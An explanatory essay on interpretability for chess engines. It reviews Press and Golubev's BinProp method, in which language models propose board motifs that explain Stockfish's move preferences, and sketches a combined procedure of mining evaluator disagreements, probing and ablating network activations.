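BinProp compares the positions that can follow two moves to explain why Stockfish prefers one of them. Press and Golubev took 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns and an alternative loses it. They had Stockfish play out several continuations of both moves. For each starting position, they kept 12 later positions that preserve the best move's advantage (positives) and 12 that follow the weaker move (negatives). They left out any position with a king in check or an obvious capture pending, which avoids half-finished exchanges like the ones behind AlphaZero's queen-capture outliers.

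BinProp sees four positives and four negatives. It ranks the motifs on its list by

Δ(f) × fit(f)

and picks the top three. Here, fit is the lower of two shares: the positives where the motif is true, and the negatives where it is false.

A superficial motif can separate the positives from the negatives perfectly. In one example, the best move captures a pawn on d4 with a pawn, and the alternative captures on b5 with the queen. The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" is true in the positives and false in the negatives. It distinguishes which of the two moves was played but doesn't explain why the best move is better.

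Press and Golubev expose such motifs with nearby negatives. They follow a good continuation almost to its end, then have the player with the advantage make a weaker move and the opponent make the best reply. The resulting position differs from one on the good continuation only in the last two half-moves, but the advantage is gone. Black still has a pawn on d6, so the motif is still true when it should be false.

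The final test uses eight unseen positives, eight unseen negatives and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups. A motif that correctly classifies all the positives and unseen negatives but none of the nearby negatives therefore scores 0, although its average accuracy is 0.67.

Nearby negatives address the problem that McGrath and colleagues raised about confounders, which usually carry over to new test positions. A nearby negative keeps most of the confounders but lacks the advantage.

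### How well the motifs did

For comparison, Press and Golubev also asked each language model to propose motifs directly from the eight example positions. Direct prompting scored an average of 0.079 across the eight models, and BinProp scored 0.235. Every model scored higher with BinProp, although the 95% interval for one model's gain includes zero. Fable 5 had the worst score with direct prompting, 0.031, and the best with BinProp, 0.296. One motif it proposed directly only checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

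A score of 0.296 is hard to judge because the lowest of three accuracies has an unusual baseline. A rule that tossed a fair coin for every position would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of its three accuracies would average about 0.35, which is higher than the score of any of the eight models. But positions from the same continuation look alike, so an irrelevant motif tends to give the same answer for all of them and score close to zero.

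Still, part of the rise from 0.079 to 0.235 could come from replacing fixed details, such as a pawn on d6, with quantities that vary between positions, such as the number of attacked squares. Scoring a list of irrelevant motifs that also vary would show how much. The average reaches 0.660 if someone who knows the answers picks the best motif from all eight models for each starting position, but picking the best of 24 coin-tossing rules in the same way would give about 0.60.

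Another experiment is more reassuring. Press and Golubev drew many sets of 10 motifs and used each set to fit a simple evaluation to Stockfish's scores. They then checked how often each evaluation agreed with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better. Evaluations built from sets with higher motif scores agreed more often, with a correlation of 0.66, an effect that irrelevant fluctuations would not produce. However, the test still measures agreement with Stockfish, which also labeled the positions the motifs came from.

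Press and Golubev also asked 15 titled players, none of them a grandmaster, to compare explanations. Each question showed two positions and two explanations from the same language model, one produced with BinProp and one with direct prompting. The players preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 choices (95% interval 48.5% to 70.9%), so the data are compatible with no preference. On questions where all the players agreed, they preferred BinProp 74.6% of the time, but the interval was wider and still included 50%. Two players who answered the same question chose the same explanation only 63% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were hard to tell apart.

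It is also unclear how much the loop's feedback contributes. In shorter runs, Press and Golubev compared the full loop with independent proposals that used about the same amount of text. Independent proposals did better for three of the four strongest models and worse for the fourth, with one run per condition. Checking motifs against the eight example positions clearly matters, since one model's score fell from 0.178 to 0.016 when the researchers dropped this check and ranked motifs by Δ alone.

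### Motifs and the engine's own reasoning

None of these tests shows that Stockfish uses the motifs. Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well a motif separates favorable from unfavorable positions, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. A motif's program reads only the board, and BinProp does not use a network's activations. If a completely different engine gave the same evaluations and continuations, BinProp would produce the same explanations for it.

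Press and Golubev also tested an older method that does start inside an engine. *Concept-Guided Chess Commentary* ranks 21 concept probes trained on Leela and has a language model write about the top five. With Fable 5 as the language model, it scored 0.051. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the method is meant to produce commentary. Press and Golubev had to translate its text into programs, and they scored every failed translation as zero. But the low score plausibly also reflects a limit of probes. A probe detects what is present in a position, such as the centralized knight that the commentary points out in one example, and a feature present after both moves cannot explain why one is better.

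BinProp also differs from disagreement mining. It compares winning positions with losing ones, so it finds what a strong evaluation rewards, including everything that players and older engines already know. Press and Golubev used it to explain nine mistakes by top players, where Stockfish preferred another move. Those are disagreements between an engine and a person, but the motifs used to explain them came from the general list, not from the disagreements.

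### A combined procedure

The loop could run on other pairs of sets. If positions where two evaluators disagree take the place of the winning set, and similar positions where they agree take the place of the losing set, then a motif with a large Δ describes the disagreement. This would supply the missing link between the two methods:

1. Collect positions where the evaluators disagree.
2. Remove those that a short search explains, or in which the engine under study is simply wrong.
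3. Group the rest.
4. Write a candidate concept for one group as a label function.
5. Test it on unseen positions.
6. Probe the network for it.
7. Alter the network's activations to test whether the network uses it.
8. Subtract what the concept explains and mine what remains.

This hypothetical example, with invented numbers, shows what each step adds. It starts from Pálsson and Björnsson's observation that Stockfish's hand-crafted evaluation often overrates an attack when a rook or queen can immediately attack the king.

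### Collecting, filtering and grouping

A researcher runs both of Stockfish 14.1's evaluations, the formula and the network, on 100,000 positions, converts the scores to expected results, and finds 3,000 positions where they differ by at least 0.20. In 1,900 of these, the gap closes once a search has played out the captures and a few more half-moves. In another 200, an independent engine agrees with the formula, so the network is probably wrong. Removing both groups leaves 900 positions.

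Existing studies filter less thoroughly. Pálsson and Björnsson inspected their disagreements without this step. Schut and colleagues required AlphaZero's preferred line to beat the inferior one by at least 0.20 in estimated value or 10% in visits, but a simple tactic would easily pass that test.

The researcher then groups the 900 positions by the term of the formula that contributes most to the gap. King safety contributes most in 300 of them. The researcher could instead group positions by activations, as in the clusters of McGrath and colleagues or the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues. Such a group can include positions that no existing term would connect, which also makes it harder to name.

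The researcher also picks 300 control positions, which have equally high king-safety scores but on which the two evaluations agree. Without them, anything that usually accompanies an attack would look typical of the disagreement. The researcher then sets aside a third of each set for later.

### Writing the label function

The researcher shows a language model some of the disagreements and some of the controls, and asks for rules that separate them. This is how three of its proposals do on the 200 disagreements and 200 controls that remain:

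| Candidate | True in disagreements | True in controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defender has castled kingside | 72% | 70% | 2 points |
| The attacker can safely check with a queen or rook | 86% | 51% | 35 points |
| The attacker can safely check with a queen or rook, and no other attacking piece reaches a square next to the king | 67% | 13% | 54 points |

Castling kingside plays the same role here as the pawn on d6 did in the earlier example. It is true in most of the disagreements, and only a comparison with the controls shows that it is unrelated to them. BinProp's threshold of 1 percentage point would not have ruled it out. With 200 positions in each set, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 5 percentage points, so the researcher needs a much higher threshold.

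The third candidate, which we can call an unsupported check, becomes the label function:

c(s) = 1 if the attacker has an unsupported check in position s, and 0 otherwise

To program the rule, the researcher has to decide what "safely" means and whether a bishop behind a pawn "reaches" the square beyond it. Different answers give slightly different concepts. If the results depend heavily on these choices, the rule may not have captured the right idea.

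Several motifs in Press and Golubev's list also concern the king. One requires at least three pieces attacking the squares next to the enemy king, and at least two more than the opponent has in return. Motifs like this describe attacks that succeed, whereas an unsupported check describes an attack that a formula scores too highly. Comparing winning and losing positions would be less likely to reveal a concept of that kind.

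### Testing it on unseen positions

The researcher now tests the rule on the positions set aside earlier. It is true in 61% of the 100 disagreements and 15% of the 100 controls. The difference has shrunk from 54 percentage points to 46, which is normal for a rule chosen because it did well on the first set. If the researcher revised the rule after seeing these results, these positions would no longer be unseen, and the new version would need to be tested on others.

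A sharper test changes the feature itself. In 50 positions with an unsupported check, the researcher moves an attacking bishop to a square from which it also bears on the king, so the label changes from 1 to 0. If the average gap between the evaluations falls from 0.26 to 0.09, the missing support probably causes the disagreement. If the gap stays at 0.26, the cause is something else that tends to accompany unsupported checks, perhaps the defender's extra pawns. Nearby negatives, by contrast, keep the board almost the same and change who is better.

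The rule might describe the disagreement perfectly without showing which evaluation is right. To find out, the researcher has an independent engine play games from the positions. If the attacker averages 0.48 points per game where the formula predicted 0.70 and the network predicted 0.47, the formula was counting attacks that don't exist.

Schut and colleagues' lessons for the student network and the grandmasters contained only examples, so the lessons could not test a description in this way.

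### Probing for it and altering the activations

So far, the candidate concept describes a difference between two evaluations, which may come only from a flaw in the formula. The network could avoid that flaw without recognizing unsupported checks, by never giving any check a large bonus. A probe can help determine whether the network does recognize them.

A probe trained on ordinary positions could score well by detecting checks and ignoring support. The researcher therefore uses only positions with a safe queen or rook check, half of them supported and half unsupported. Suppose the probe is right in 62% of cases on the raw input, 60% on an untrained network's first layer and 81% on the trained network's. Training has then made it easier for a probe to tell supported checks from unsupported ones. If the trained network also gave about 60%, the rule could still correctly describe the formula's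 mistakes, but there would be no evidence that the network had learned the concept.

To find out whether the network uses it, the researcher takes the probe's direction *v*, scaled to length 1, and removes it from the activations *z*:

z′ = z − (v · z)v

If the network relies on this information to discount unsupported checks, removing it should move the network's evaluation towards the formula's. Suppose the attacker's average expected score rises from 0.47 to 0.58, while removing a random direction of the same size gives 0.48 and evaluations of positions without checks hardly change. That would be good evidence that the network uses the information, although the altered activations never arise in play.

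Researchers have already altered activations in Leela, where Jenner and colleagues showed that the network uses information about future moves. Schut and colleagues tried a related test on AlphaZero, in which they strengthened a concept instead of removing it:

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(|z| / |v|)v

Here |z| and |v| are the lengths of the two vectors, α runs from 0 to 1, and β sets the size of the addition. The researchers used puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, with 100 positions for each theme. After they strengthened the vector for a theme, AlphaZero's policy chose a correct move in more of that theme's puzzles.

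This is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the formula also shrinks the original activations. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.01, the value Schut and colleagues prefer, it halves the activations and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as the originals. Shrinking the activations without adding anything would be a useful control. But vectors that had done better on test positions brought larger improvements, which shrinking alone would not obviously explain. In the main text of their paper, Schut and colleagues report this test only for the labeled themes, not for the new concepts they taught to the grandmasters.

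### Mining what remains

Suppose that the average gap between the evaluations is 0.28 in positions with an unsupported check and 0.08 in all others. The researcher can subtract the difference, 0.20, wherever the label is 1:

remaining gap = gap − 0.20 × c(s)

The gap for a position with an unsupported check drops from 0.30 to 0.10, so the position now ranks below one with no such check, whose gap stays at 0.24. The top of the list then contains disagreements that need a different explanation, and the researcher starts again. As in the earlier example with material, overlap between features could partly hide a second concept.

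BinProp does a simple version of this step by giving the language model examples of positions that the current motifs fail to separate. In the short runs, three of the four strongest models scored higher without these examples, and the other scored lower. There was only one run per condition, so it's unclear whether the examples help.

### Which steps researchers have carried out

Researchers have carried out most of the steps, but none of the studies below takes a single candidate through the whole sequence.

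| Study | Steps carried out | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Collected a probe's largest errors, found clusters and a shared feature, and had a separate probe for that feature | A test of the pattern on new positions, and any change to the activations |
| Pálsson and Björnsson | Collected disagreements, described their themes, and probed for the formula's existing terms | A label function for the themes |
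| Schut and colleagues | Collected and filtered disagreements, grouped positions by concept vector, and tested on unseen positions | A label function, and a reported test of whether AlphaZero uses the new concepts |
| Jenner and colleagues | Chose puzzles by disagreement, probed for future moves, and altered activations | A concept that came from the disagreements |
| Sandmann and colleagues | Collected disagreements between layers, described them with Stockfish's terms, and shifted activations | A new label function, and a probe for it |
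| Press and Golubev | Wrote label functions and tested them on unseen positions | Disagreements as the starting point, and any look inside the engine |

The rows for Schut and colleagues and for Press and Golubev may be the easiest to combine. A concept vector can sort any number of positions into those that fit it and those that don't, and a loop like BinProp could then search for a program that reproduces the sorting. If it found one that also worked on new positions, the concept would have a definition, and strong players could say whether they already knew it. If every program failed, the vector might be noise, or it might represent something the language models cannot yet describe.
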